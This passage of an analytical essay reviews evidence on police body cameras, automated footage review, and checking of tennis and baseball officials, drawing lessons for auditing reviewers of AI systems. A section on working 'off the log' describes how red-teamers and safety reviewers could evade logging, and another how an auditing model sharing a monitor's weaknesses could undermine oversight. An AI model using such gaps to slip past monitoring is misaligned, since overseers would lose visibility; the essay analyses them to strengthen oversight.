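| Broke the rules on both kinds of shift | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable difference | 0.009 (−0.127 to 0.146) |

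We can learn little about cameras from the four sites where the rules broke down completely, because officers there may have used the cameras in much the same way on every shift. But if the published standard errors are right, the gap between the group with a 37% fall and the group with a 71% rise is nearly four times its own standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

### Problems with the comparison

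Shifts within each site were randomly assigned to have cameras, so a well-run department would not show a fall on camera shifts just because its officers behave better in general. But police forces were not randomly assigned to follow the rules, and cameras may have more effect in a well-run department. Supervisors who insist on recording may also watch the footage and punish what they see, and this could produce the benefit, rather than the removal of officers' choice.

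The compliant group was also small, with 160 of the 2,122 officers, 115 of them at one site. The other two sites had 23 and 22 officers and identical figures for population, number of shifts and officer hours, which suggests they were two parts of the same force. The paper's abstract lists four sites in the group where force rose, but its text and table list three. Four would bring the total to eleven sites instead of ten, so the abstract is probably wrong.

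The measure of compliance was fairly crude. The researchers used metadata to classify the largest compliant site, but read daily logs by hand for the two small ones. A camera shift with a single minute of footage would pass the metadata test, so "compliant" doesn't mean that officers recorded every encounter. The researchers had planned from the start to compare subgroups, but they didn't have the data on officers' discretion when they first analysed the use of force, so they could have known each site's results when they classified it.

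The researchers divided the number of times officers themselves reported using force by the number of arrests. If officers made fewer arrests on camera shifts, this rate would rise even if they used force no more often.

Ariel and colleagues offer two explanations for the 71% rise. Officers may switch on their cameras when an encounter is already turning violent, and switching one on at a tense moment may make the other person more aggressive. The first can't explain the rise by itself, because the trials counted all force used on a shift, filmed or not, and violent encounters should have been equally common on both kinds of shift. The second could explain it, and so could better reporting by officers who knew they had just filmed a struggle.

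### Why recorded incidents are different

Comparing randomly assigned shifts is much better than comparing the incidents that officers recorded with those they did not, because officers tend to record when there is trouble.

In an early pilot in Phoenix, Arizona, police officers switched on their cameras in about 39% of incidents involving violent offences, 26.5% of those involving property crime and 6.5% of traffic offences, according to CrimeSolutions. Violent incidents are more likely to end in force whether or not a camera is on.

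Suppose officers attend 100 tense calls and 900 routine ones. They use force in 20% of the tense calls and 1% of the routine ones, and the camera has no effect on anyone. They record 80% of the tense calls and a third of the routine ones.

| Type of call | Recorded calls | Recorded calls with force | Unrecorded calls | Unrecorded calls with force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
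| Routine | 300 | 3 | 600 | 6 |
| All | 380 | 19 (5.0%) | 620 | 10 (1.6%) |

Force appears to be three times as common when the camera is on. Comparing tense calls only with other tense calls would remove the difference here, but real police records don't include everything an officer notices on arrival. The bias can also go the other way. If officers leave the camera off when they expect to break the rules, the recordings will make their conduct look better than it is.

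### Assigned a camera, or using one?

Huff, Katz and Hedberg (2020), in *A randomized controlled trial of the impact of body-worn camera activation*, tried to separate the effect of giving an officer a camera from the effect of switching it on. Their trial covered 436 Phoenix officers. A lottery first picked 144 officers, who were asked to wear a camera, but only 47 agreed. A second lottery then picked a few dozen others, who were required to wear one. According to CrimeSolutions, the comparison group had 277 officers and the data covered 18 months. Supervisors filled in the reports on force instead of the officers involved.

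Assigning officers cameras made no detectable difference to arrests or complaints. When officers switched their cameras on, complaints were less likely, but arrests and the use of force were more likely. Officers were also less likely to have started the incidents they recorded.

The researchers used instrumental variables rather than simply comparing recorded and unrecorded incidents. In its simplest form, this method takes the difference in complaints between officers who were assigned cameras by lottery and those who weren't, then divides it by the share of incidents the first group recorded, to allow for cameras that stayed off. If officers assigned cameras received 2 fewer complaints per 10,000 incidents and recorded half their incidents, the effect of recording would be 4 fewer per 10,000. This assumes that a camera has no effect while it is off, which may be wrong if people can see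 it on the officer's chest.

The scaling also increases the uncertainty. In the simple version, if the effect of assignment is indistinguishable from zero, the effect of recording usually is too. Huff and colleagues found that recording clearly affected arrests and complaints, although assignment alone had no clear effect on either, so their results must depend on more than the lottery. Their model also adjusted for the type of incident and whether the officer had volunteered. According to CrimeSolutions, the comparison group for recorded incidents included some where officers had a camera but left it off. Some of the difference could therefore still reflect which incidents officers chose to record, especially in the results on use of force.

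### What makes officers press the button

The rules on when recording starts seem to matter a good deal. *The Achilles heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Katz and Huff, 2022) examined 146,601 incidents in Phoenix involving officers with cameras. Officers at first had to start recording when they made contact with someone, and activation under that rule was 40%, according to a summary of the study, *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022). Activation was 73% under a later rule that required officers to start recording on their way to a call. Katz said it was about 90% by May 2022 (Hahne, 2022, *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation*).

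An earlier starting point leaves less room for judgement. The drive to a call is also a convenient time to start the camera, since officers may have other things to think about once they arrive. But the researchers warn against treating their findings as causal. The cameras were new when the study began, and officers may have recorded more as they got used to them. Activation also rose after the department announced the change, months before the rule took effect.

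Officers varied widely in how often they recorded. Huff, White and colleagues (2024), in *Officer-Level Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Police Body-Worn Camera Activation*, followed 149 officers in the Phoenix trial, who recorded between 0% and 88% of their calls. Some recorded less over time, and others recorded more for a while and then less. Officers' characteristics and performance explained little of this variation. In the larger study, men recorded about 70% of incidents and women 59%, and activation differed between precincts, which might reflect the habits of the people officers worked with. Volunteers recorded no more than officers ordered to wear cameras. *High-Stakes Administrative Discretion*, which tested other possible explanations within one department, found that an officer's job strongly predicted activation.

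Supervisors in Phoenix check compliance each week by picking one video at random for each officer. They can spot a camera that started late, but they miss encounters that were never recorded. To find those, they would have to start from the list of calls.

Missing videos don't necessarily lead to discipline either. Cronkite News reported that since 2021 Phoenix officers had failed to switch on a camera in one of every 25 encounters in which they injured or killed someone. The department found policy violations in only 7 of those 348 cases, and its data don't show whether those violations concerned the cameras. The rules allow exceptions, so some of the other officers may have had good reasons for not recording.

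### Cameras that start themselves

If the problem is that officers choose when to record, technology could remove some of that choice. Moreno (2026), in *Hands Off*, studied a holster sensor that starts the camera when an officer draws a weapon. Use of force fell by 36% to 44% in departments that adopted the sensor, while ordinary cameras had no significant effect. Departments with sensors also uploaded 52% to 95% more videos per encounter, and their arrest rates did not change.

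In *Hands Off*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Moreno compared changes in departments that had the sensors with changes elsewhere over the same period, which was possible because departments adopted them at different times. The method works if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. But departments chose for themselves whether to adopt the sensors, and one that bought them because it was cracking down on force might have seen its use of force fall anyway.

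The rise in videos is also surprisingly large. Officers draw weapons in only a small share of encounters, so the sensor alone is unlikely to explain an increase of more than half. Officers may have remembered to record at other times because of the sensor, or departments may have tightened their recording rules when they installed it. If the rules changed, the thesis would still be evidence that more recording helps, but not that the sensor does.

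In the Washington trial, officers uploaded plenty of video, but the cameras had no detectable effect. This is the main evidence against the idea that cameras reliably improve conduct as long as officers turn them on. But the number of videos doesn't show whether officers started recording before an encounter became tense, so the trial doesn't settle whether early or automatic recording would have worked better.

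### Recording the whole shift in São Paulo

Unlike most forces, the military police of São Paulo, Brazil, introduced cameras that recorded throughout the shift. Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence*, compared precincts in the metropolitan area as the cameras arrived in three waves between June 2021 and April 2022. They estimate that police killed 51.8% fewer people because of the cameras. They found no significant change in citizens' resistance to officers and no sign that officers were doing less work.

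Killings are harder to leave out of official statistics than shoves, so this result is less vulnerable to poor reporting than most. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the first cameras tended to go to units that killed more people, although trends before the cameras arrived were similar. Officers also had to review their subordinates' footage regularly, so the study can't separate the effects of continuous recording and review.

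The improvement did not last. On-duty military police in São Paulo state killed 256 people in 2022 and 649 in 2024, a rise of 153.5%, according to *As câmeras corporais na Polícia Militar do Estado de São Paulo* (2025), a report by the Brazilian public security research group Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública. In 2023 the state government had launched a programme to replace the cameras with models that would not record continuously. Officers would start the recording, or the control room or automatic triggers would start it remotely. The government's main argument for the change was the cost of storing routine footage.

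The timing suggests that this change did not cause the rise in killings. The state signed the contract for the new cameras only in September 2024. That December, in *Suspensão de Liminar 1.696* (2024), the president of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered the state to keep continuous recording until it could prove that the new system worked. Tests had found that some of the automatic triggers were not yet available.

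Five of the ten São Paulo police battalions that killed the most people in 2024 used cameras, including the deadliest, which killed 55. Disciplinary proceedings had fallen since 2022. Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025) points to weaker oversight and less political support, and notes that the pandemic may have contributed to the earlier fall in deaths. São Paulo's experience suggests that even continuous recording may do little when officers no longer expect consequences.

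Officers had only partial control over the system that eventually replaced it. In a settlement recorded in the STF's *Termo de Audiência de Conciliação* (2025), the state agreed that the control room would start cameras automatically whenever it dispatched officers to a call. If an officer stopped recording during the call, the camera would restart within a minute and recover the missing footage from a 90-second buffer. Nogueira (2026) reports in *Relatório enviado ao STF mostra avanço na automação de câmeras corporais* that remote activation accounted for more than 93% of recordings by August 2026.

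That figure covers only the recordings that exist, so it can't show how many encounters officers failed to record. Jornal de Brasília's *Homem é morto por PMs na zona leste de São Paulo* (2026) reported that in one fatal shooting in July, the officers themselves said their cameras started only after the shots.

Killings have stayed high but have not jumped again. There were 356 in the first half of 2026, down from 365 a year earlier (Jornal de Brasília, *Polícia de SP matou 13 pessoas por semana no 1º semestre*, 2026). From January 2023 to August 2026, the state's police killed someone about every 12 hours, compared with every 21 hours in 2022. *Polícia de São Paulo mata uma pessoa a cada 12 horas* (Andrade, 2026) quotes a public security specialist who blames the current government for abandoning its predecessor's policy of restraining police violence. With so much else changing, these totals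 can't show whether the new cameras work better or worse than the old ones.

### How AI reviewers could work off the log

AI reviewers have less control than police officers over when the recorder runs, but they can often do part of the work where it isn't recorded. The examples below are inferences from how the jobs work, not documented cases.

A red-teamer could try attacks from a private account before starting the logged session. Suppose 4 of 40 attacks work, and the red-teamer then repeats those 4 in the company's tool along with one that fails. The logged success rate is 80%, but the real rate was 10%. The company still learns about four faults, which may be what it most needs to know. But it doesn't find out about the other 35 attacks that the model resisted, so it may misjudge how hard the model is to break and pay someone else to try those attacks again.

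This kind of rehearsal is easy when the model is already public. If the model is unreleased and available only through the company's tool, a red-teamer could still practise on an older version, but the tool would log any attacks they tried on the new one.

Safety reviewers could settle a case by voice or private chat and log only the outcome. If two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful cases, work separately and make unrelated mistakes, only 4% of harmful cases will get past both. If one phones the other and copies the verdict, 20% will get past both, but the log will show two names and two decisions either way. Talking to a colleague can also improve a decision, so banning it would be a mistake. The company could have each reviewer enter a verdict before they talk and give a reason if they change it afterwards.

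People can also choose what to report after the work is over. If a red-teamer writes up only the attacks that succeeded, a reader can't tell whether three successes came from 10 attempts or 1,000. Phoenix police made similar choices with video. Cronkite News obtained uncut footage for nine of the department's public video briefings and found that six left out delays in giving medical aid to people officers had shot. A complete log of a red-teaming session is similarly of little use to someone who receives only the summary.

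Off-log work is easier to detect in some jobs than in others. Researchers in Phoenix could calculate how often officers recorded incidents because the police had a separate list of them. A company can similarly check its queue of flagged cases for any that a safety reviewer closed without opening the transcript. But it has no list of the attacks that a red-teamer might have tried at home. Auditing more of the logged sessions won't uncover those, so the company would do better to restrict, where it can, access to the model outside the logged tool.

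## Does recording change conduct if nobody reviews it?

The weekly check in Phoenix covers one random video per officer. In the Washington trial, officers with cameras uploaded about 13 videos a week each, and at that rate the Phoenix check would cover about 8% of an officer's videos. According to CrimeSolutions, each precinct's inspections lieutenant must also review at least one video a month, which adds little. Phoenix may still review a larger share than most departments. In Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, the criminologist Michael White says that police, communities and prosecutors often review less than 5% of footage.

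Random checks at the Phoenix rate are more likely to catch repeated misconduct than a single incident. If an officer insults someone on video once a month, there is about a 62% chance that a supervisor will pick at least one of those videos within a year, compared with 8% if the officer does it once a year. Supervisors who choose the videos themselves may catch less. Ian Adams, a former police officer who now studies policing at the University of South Carolina, said in the podcast interview *Policing in the Age of AI with Ian Adams* that busy sergeants probably pick the easier videos.

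Adams also says that a proper audit takes at least an hour for each hour of footage, and doubts that American police have the staff for it. The task is sometimes smaller. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites a year-long London trial in which 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video. About seven people working full time could have watched all of it. But that is only 15 hours per officer, and cameras that ran throughout every shift would produce about a hundred times as much.

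### Why an unwatched record deters so little

If almost no recordings are audited, the expected penalty for misconduct is close to zero, however good the cameras are. *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, a report on a trial in Arizona, argues that cameras can restrain only officers who believe someone will review the footage. A new camera might therefore improve conduct for a while even if nobody reviews the footage, but stop doing so once officers notice that misconduct goes unpunished.

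A supervisor can retrieve unwatched footage after a complaint or an injury, so cameras probably have some deterrent effect in encounters that are likely to end in a complaint, and very little in routine ones. Officers in the London trial said that prosecutors and secondary investigators often couldn't view the footage. Teams with cameras still received 33% fewer allegations per officer, though allegations can fall without any change in conduct.

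Police in Santa Catarina and São Paulo both recorded and reviewed footage, so the large falls in the use of force and in killings there can't show how much the review contributed. A better test would take officers who already wear cameras and review the footage of some of them, chosen at random. Software that analyses recordings has made such a test affordable.

### What the software scores

Truleo, an American company, sells software that transcribes the audio from all of a department's body cameras and scores the officers' words. Profanity, insults and threats count as unprofessional. To earn the highest rating, an officer has to use appropriate language and explain their actions, for example by telling a driver why they were stopped. Adams says in WBHM's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* that officers get points for explanations of more than 25 words. In Police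 Magazine, the company also lists expressing gratitude, asking questions and using formal address, such as "sir" and "ma'am".

Officers can look up their own scores, and the software emails congratulations to those who do well and alerts supervisors to unprofessional incidents. According to the Denver Post's *Unprofessionalism Down when Colo. Police Used AI Bodycam Review* (2024), the software does not consider tone of voice or the use of force. An officer who explained themselves politely could therefore score well even if the encounter ended in unjustified force.

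### Aurora and Richland County

Adams, McLean and Alpert (2026), in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence*, tested the software in two randomised trials, registering their plans in advance. One was in the police department of Aurora, Colorado, which was under a consent decree, a court-enforced reform programme, after the state's attorney general found a pattern of racially biased policing. The other was in the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina, which had no such outside oversight. Substandard conduct fell significantly in Aurora, and highly professional conduct became more common in Richland.

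A lottery divided the officers into three groups. One saw their own scores, another heard about their scores from a supervisor, and a control group got no feedback. The software must have scored the control group's recordings too, since the trials used those scores as the outcome. The trials therefore compared officers who learned the results of a review with officers who didn't. If the control officers knew that software was reviewing their footage, the comparison would not measure any effect of that knowledge.

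The best-known figures come from an executive summary that reached the press in August 2024, before peer review. It reported that unprofessional incidents among 220 officers in Aurora fell by 57% over six months. They fell by 48% for officers who saw their own scores and by 67% for those who heard from supervisors. In Richland, where 180 officers took part, highly professional conduct rose by 82%.

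The Aurora percentages for the two feedback groups are changes from a baseline, and the summary gave no figure for the control group. That figure matters because the department was under pressure to reform, so conduct might have improved anyway. If incidents in the control group had fallen by 30%, for example, a 57% fall in the feedback groups would mean that feedback had reduced incidents by only about 39%. The journal article's significant result makes it unlikely that outside pressure caused the whole improvement, but the 57% is a poor estimate of the software's effect.

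It is also unclear why the two departments improved in different ways. Adams and colleagues think the effects depended on each department's circumstances. Richland's deputies may have had few insults and threats to cut, so they could improve only at the top of the scale. But with only two departments to compare, many other differences between them could explain the results equally well.

Adams told Asher that feedback through supervisors did more to reduce bad conduct, while feedback sent straight to officers did more to encourage very good conduct. This may be because supervisors deter people and private feedback teaches them. If so, a company could send reviewers their own results to help them improve, and involve managers when someone keeps skipping checks. But the main drop in bad conduct was in Aurora and the main rise in good conduct was in Richland, so the pattern could instead reflect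 a difference between the departments.

### A smaller trial in Arizona

In a six-month trial, White's team at Arizona State University randomly assigned officers in the Apache Junction and Casa Grande police departments to work with or without Truleo. The two departments together had just under 100 officers. In both, officers with the software were more likely to earn a high professionalism rating, but the differences were not statistically significant. With so few officers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

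Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction and in some analyses that pooled the two departments. This may be the most important result from any of the trials, because the software doesn't score force and officers couldn't reduce it just by talking differently for the microphone. The software may have reduced force by rewarding explanations. WBHM describes a study of nearly 600 traffic stops in Oakland, California, in which encounters were more likely to escalate when officers began with orders instead of reasons.

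However, the pooled results were sensitive to corrections for multiple comparisons. The Arizona team compared six kinds of outcome (professionalism, force, complaints, stops, arrests and citations) in two departments. If the software had no effect and the 12 comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would cross the usual 5% significance threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.42%. A fall in force that is significant only before correction justifies a larger trial but doesn't establish that the software reduces violence.

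Arnold Ventures' *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology* describes plans to include a third agency, the much larger Arizona Department of Public Safety, whose results could give a clearer answer. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, funded the trial and has also given money to Truleo.

### When the tool under test measures the result

Most of the evidence that Truleo improves conduct consists of better Truleo scores. This is a problem because officers who get feedback learn what earns a high score, and the control group doesn't. White says officers in Arizona were well aware of what they could say to get a congratulatory email. Random mistakes by the software would be less serious, because they would affect all the groups and tend to hide a real difference.

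Suppose officers give a useful explanation in 20 of every 100 encounters, and the software rates those 20 as highly professional. After a few months of feedback, they still give 20 useful explanations, but they also pad their remarks past 25 words in another 16 encounters. The score has risen by 80%, but the public is no better informed. Some officers told Adams's team that they were deliberately playing by the software's rules. Adams wonders whether this matters if officers end up behaving as they should. It probably doesn't for a simple rule like "don't insult people", but it matters more when the score is only a rough measure of what the department wants.

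A stronger trial would have people rate a sample of recordings without knowing which group each officer was in. *Artificial intelligence in police research* made a similar comparison between human coders and TrustStat, a different program, using footage from a randomised trial of de-escalation training in Virginia Beach. The human coders had found that trained officers were less likely to repeat commands and more likely to try to start a personal conversation. The program's scores showed no significant difference in either behaviour, but they were higher for trained officers on respect, calm and tone.

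Both methods therefore suggested that the training worked, though they agreed only loosely about individual officers. The strongest correlation between the program's scores and the three behaviours the coders recorded was −0.38, between respect and repeating commands, so those two measures shared only about 14% of their variation. The company that makes TrustStat also designed the training, and refused to explain how the program calculates its scores. But the officers had no reason to change their behaviour to suit the program, because the researchers ran it on old footage.

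A study described by NIJ, the research agency of the US Justice Department, found closer agreement. TrustStat's median rating was 89.49, which did not differ significantly from the ratings of any group of human coders. But similar medians don't show that the program and the coders agreed about the same videos. A program that rated every officer 89 would have nearly the same median, but it couldn't identify the officers who need correction.

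### How accurate are machine reviewers?

Newer systems can analyse the picture as well as the sound. Mustafa and Husain tested four of them on 27 public recordings from British police. All four processed a minute of footage in less than 39 seconds. But 13.6% of the events reported by the best system overall weren't supported by the footage, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. Such a system could give an officer a bad score because someone else swore. The recordings totalled only 118 minutes, and they overrepresented severe, high-profile incidents, so these systems may do better on routine footage.

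Other tests have given similarly mixed results. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that models failed to identify basic details in one case out of four, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research describes models that were about 72% to 91% accurate at distinguishing low-level encounters in New York from stops that legally require reasonable suspicion. Its researchers propose using the models to choose footage for people to examine, which is much safer than scoring officers automatically.

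### Why Aurora stopped

Aurora let its one-year, $250,000 contract with Truleo end in March 2024. A city spokesman cited inaccurate transcriptions. Such errors cast some doubt on the trial, since the software calculated its scores from those transcriptions. Truleo's chief executive blamed a change of leadership. The interim police chief who introduced the system, a former adviser to Truleo, had left in January.

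Two other cities dropped the software after disputes with police unions. In Seattle, the union learned about it from media reports, and the department cancelled its contract in early 2023. In Vallejo, California, the police chief who had introduced it left within a year of the dispute, and the next chief cancelled it. Open Vallejo's *Under union pressure Vallejo police chief ends body camera analysis* (2023) quotes a Truleo employee who said the cancellation came after the software began to reveal unprofessional conduct. The company has an interest in that explanation, but an audit programme that depends on one supportive manager may well end when it starts to find problems.

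Heydari, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) evaluated Truleo from a civil liberties perspective in *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*. They think automated review could make much better use of footage, but worry that it will never reach its potential while the police alone control the data. They recommend independent tests of the claimed benefits, democratic approval before a department uses the software, and continuing public input into its design and operation. They also want the law to treat footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public. Arnold Ventures funded this evaluation too.

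A company that audits its own AI reviewers has the same sort of control, because it can keep the logs to itself, stop the audit and publish nothing. Giving an outside auditor access to the logs would help, but it would also expose any private user data in them.

### What a machine audit would mean for AI reviewers

Checking every log by machine should be cheaper for an AI company than for a police department. Aurora's contract works out to about $2 for each of the 124,443 videos in the trial. A reviewer's log is mostly text already, so the software wouldn't have to transcribe speech or identify speakers. It could compare the reviewer's written reason with the case file to check whether the reviewer mentioned the important evidence.

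Auditing every case can make up for a lot of inaccuracy, at least for deterrence. In the deterrence calculation, skipping a check is no longer worthwhile when p × (d − e) × F exceeds c. The table uses hypothetical figures, with c set at $10, to compare careful human auditors who audit 5% of cases with a fairly inaccurate program that audits them all.

| | People audit 5% of cases | Software audits every case |
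|---|---|---|
| Chance that an audit spots a skipped check (d) | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that an audit wrongly accuses a careful reviewer (e) | 2% | 10% |
| Penalty needed to deter skipping (F) | about $417 | $50 |
| Wrongful accusations per 1,000 careful reviews | 1 | 100 |

The program deters skipping with a much smaller penalty, but it wrongly accuses careful reviewers a hundred times as often. Few people would put up with this for long. The company could have a person check each accusation before anyone acts on it, and this would still be far less work than auditing every case by hand. That person would have to look at the underlying case, not just approve the program's verdict.

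The calculation also treats the program's mistakes as random, but in practice reviewers will learn what it tends to get wrong. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) lists the risk that constantly monitored officers will follow the rules strictly even when a situation needs more flexibility. A safety reviewer might similarly escalate every case that resembles one the program once marked them down for, or write the kind of explanation it tends to approve.

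Machine audits could be especially harmful if the auditing program shares the weaknesses of the AI that the reviewer is supposed to check. Suppose a careful reviewer escalates a deletion that a monitor has wrongly labelled "probably benign". If the company built its auditing program on the same model as the monitor, the program may well label the deletion benign too and count the escalation as a false alarm. After a few such corrections, the reviewer has good reason to start agreeing with the monitor, and the audit would then be reinforcing automation bias. The company could guard against this by sending every disagreement between a reviewer and the program to a second person who sees neither verdict.

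## Do referees, doctors and peer reviewers judge better when they are checked?

Referees, doctors and peer reviewers are more like AI safety reviewers than patrol officers are, because their job is to judge. A line judge decides whether a ball was in, a doctor whether a patch of bowel looks healthy, and a peer reviewer whether a paper is sound. In tennis and baseball, checking changed which mistakes officials made, but it is less clear whether it changed how hard they tried. Doctors on camera seem to have looked more carefully. Peer reviewers who expected an audience spent longer on their reviews, but the reviews were no better.

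### Tennis before and after Hawk-Eye

Hawk-Eye is a camera system that works out where a tennis ball landed, with an average error of 3.6 mm according to its makers. In March 2006 professional tournaments began letting players use it to challenge line calls. Each player had two or three challenges a set and lost one only when a challenge failed. A stadium screen showed where the ball had landed, so everyone could see when the officials were wrong.

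*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 men's tennis matches from before players could challenge calls with 589 from afterwards. Hawk-Eye had already been recording the ball at some tournaments before 2006, so the researchers could judge both periods by the same standard and count mistakes that nobody challenged. The data didn't include the officials' original calls, so the researchers inferred them from what happened next. For example, if a ball landed out but the player who hit it won the point, the officials must have called it in.

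Once players could challenge calls, officials called more of the closest balls "in". Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, which is less than a third of a ball's width, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points from about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points.

Both figures are uncertain. Chance alone would produce a rise as large as the first about 5% of the time and a fall as large as the second about 26% of the time. There is stronger evidence that errors just outside the line rose relative to errors in the first 40 mm inside it. The difference was 14.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 26 points. So officials probably started to favour "in", but it's hard to say by how much.

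### Why officials preferred one mistake to the other

Almog and colleagues think the reason is what happens after a successful challenge. If officials wrongly call a ball in during a rally, the correction ends the point and the challenger wins it. If they wrongly call it out, they have stopped a rally that should have continued. The chair umpire then has to decide whether to replay the point or award it, which means guessing whether the other player could have returned the ball, and the players may well argue about the decision. An official who isn't sure can avoid this by letting play go on.

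The chance of being overturned would, by itself, have pushed officials the other way, towards calling more balls out. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 33.8% of mistaken "in" calls but only 21.6% of mistaken "out" calls. If officials considered both the chance of a reversal and how unpleasant it would be, as in the deterrence sum, a reversed "out" call must have felt at least 1.6 times as bad as a reversed "in" call. That seems plausible, but nobody measured how officials felt about either.

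During a match, officials also called more close balls in after a challenge overturned an "out" call, and fewer in after a challenge overturned an "in" call. The response to each overturned "out" call was 8.9 points larger than to each overturned "in" call, which fits the idea that officials particularly disliked wrongly calling a ball out. Being wrong seems to have mattered more than being challenged, since officials moved 11.5 points further towards "in" after an overturned "out" call than after a challenge that upheld one.

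Differences between tournaments can't explain these patterns, because the comparison is within matches. But players choose which calls to challenge, so the challenges weren't random. The data also cover whole crews of officials, so the official who changed may not have been the one who made the mistake.

The comparison between periods wasn't randomised either. Almost all the matches without challenges came first, and the mix of tournaments changed. When the researchers used only events that appeared in both periods, the 14.5-point gap shrank to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant, partly because this left half as many tournaments. A senior tennis official told them that training and assessment had not changed much, and that nobody had instructed umpires to call more balls in. That would rule out the most obvious alternative explanation, but it is only one person's account.

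Television viewers could already see some Hawk-Eye replays before 2006, so the study compares limited public exposure with much more immediate exposure. It may therefore understate the effect of introducing checks where there were none.

### Did the officials try harder?

Tennis officials showed no sign of concentrating less when they knew a machine would correct their mistakes. Their error rate for balls within 100 mm of the line fell by 1.1 percentage points, from about 14%. The standard error was 0.8 points, so the result is consistent with anything from a fall of nearly 3 points to a rise of about half a point. That makes a large decline in care unlikely, but it isn't good evidence of an improvement.

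The average may combine different effects on fast and slow balls. Serves averaged 150 km/h, and officials made about as many mistakes on them as before. Other shots averaged 83 km/h, and the error rate on those fell by 2.3 points, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Almog and colleagues suggest that slower shots leave more room for attention to help. On serves within 20 mm of the line, the hardest calls, the error rate rose by 7.3 points. Checking can change what officials call when they're unsure, even though it can't help them see the ball better.

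If that is right, AI reviewers should have more room to improve than line judges do, because an unsure safety reviewer can reopen the transcript and a rater can look up a fact. However, the check in tennis was almost perfect, and its result came within seconds. Reviewers who distrust an audit, or who hear about it weeks later, may respond less or just argue with the result.

### Baseball umpires moved the boundary

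Baseball offers a way to tell whether officials who are checked judge more carefully or only change what they call when they are unsure. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire has to decide whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an imaginary rectangle above home plate. A pitch that did is a strike, which counts against the batter, and any other is a ball. In 2026 Major League Baseball began to let players challenge these calls, with a camera system making the final decision.

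*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026, along with 8,447 challenges, 53.6% of which succeeded. It estimated where umpires placed the edge of the strike zone and how sharply their calls switched from ball to strike around it. The edge will be sharper if an umpire sees pitches more accurately, but will move without getting sharper if the umpire has only become more reluctant to call strikes.

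In 2026 the edge moved inwards by more than the trend in earlier seasons predicted, but it was no sharper than predicted. Compared with the average for 2015 to 2025, umpires made the following mistakes on pitches near the edge:

| Type of pitch | Outside the zone but called a strike | Inside the zone but called a ball | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-seam fastball | 41.9% → 25.0% | 15.3% → 15.4% | 27.1% → 19.9% |
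| Curveball | 43.5% → 29.2% | 14.3% → 15.5% | 26.1% → 21.9% |
| Changeup | 40.8% → 20.2% | 13.3% → 18.1% | 26.9% → 19.2% |

Umpires made fewer mistakes overall, but almost all of the improvement came from calling fewer strikes on pitches outside the strike zone. On changeups, slow pitches meant to look like fast ones, they also called significantly more balls on pitches inside it.

We can't credit challenges with the whole improvement, because the league changed its definition of the strike zone in the same year. Lee and colleagues measured every season against the new definition, so some of the earlier "mistakes" may have been correct under the old one. They adjusted for this when they estimated the edge, but every umpire came under the challenge system at once, so there was no unchecked group for comparison.

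Individual corrections had only a brief effect. When a challenge turned a ball into a strike, the umpire called a slightly larger zone at that edge for the rest of the game. Umpires may also have called a slightly smaller zone after a strike was changed to a ball, but that effect was statistically uncertain. Neither change was detectable by the start of the umpire's next game, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a small lasting effect. If human AI safety reviewers respond similarly, occasional corrections won't teach them much, and a company would need to send them regularly.

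Umpires also got feedback on only some of their mistakes. Even when a call was wrong by one to three inches, the batting side challenged it only 19% to 30% of the time, and the fielding side 31% to 65%. A company that relied on users' appeals to find its reviewers' mistakes would have a more lopsided version of this problem, because users may appeal when reviewers block a harmless conversation but will not when reviewers miss a harmful one.

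### Does scrutiny reduce favouritism?

Some evidence suggests that checking can also make judgements fairer. *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, *American Economic Review*, 2011) found that baseball umpires favoured pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. They did so only where there was little scrutiny: in ballparks without a computerised system that monitored their calls, at poorly attended games, and on pitches that couldn't end the batter's turn. SMU, the university where Sulaeman worked, reported that in unmonitored parks the pattern held for white, Hispanic and black umpires.

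If this is right, monitoring can restrain a bias that umpires may not notice, but the finding is disputed. Birnbaum (2010), in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?*, examined an early version of the study and was not convinced. Baseball Prospectus' *Caught Looking Two New Looks at Umpires and Racial Bias* describes two later papers that revisited the question with more data, one covering 1997 to 2008 and the other 1989 to 2010, where the original covered 2004 to 2008. *Racial Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, a working paper, discusses how the results can depend on the data, the statistical model, the period and how researchers classify people by race. A small bias that depends on such choices is weak evidence that monitoring helps, particularly as the league did not assign the monitoring systems to ballparks at random.

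Before 2026, umpires also tended to call a smaller strike zone for star batters, which made batting easier for them. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between stars and other batters narrowed once players could challenge calls. But umpires continued to call a larger zone when the count favoured the batter and a smaller one when it favoured the pitcher. Checking seems to have weakened only one of these two long-standing habits.

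Raters have habits, such as preferring the longer of two answers. An audit that compares raters with each other will miss any habit they all share. A company could detect a shared preference for longer answers by mixing test cases into the raters' work in which the shorter answer is right.

### Doctors who know the camera is on

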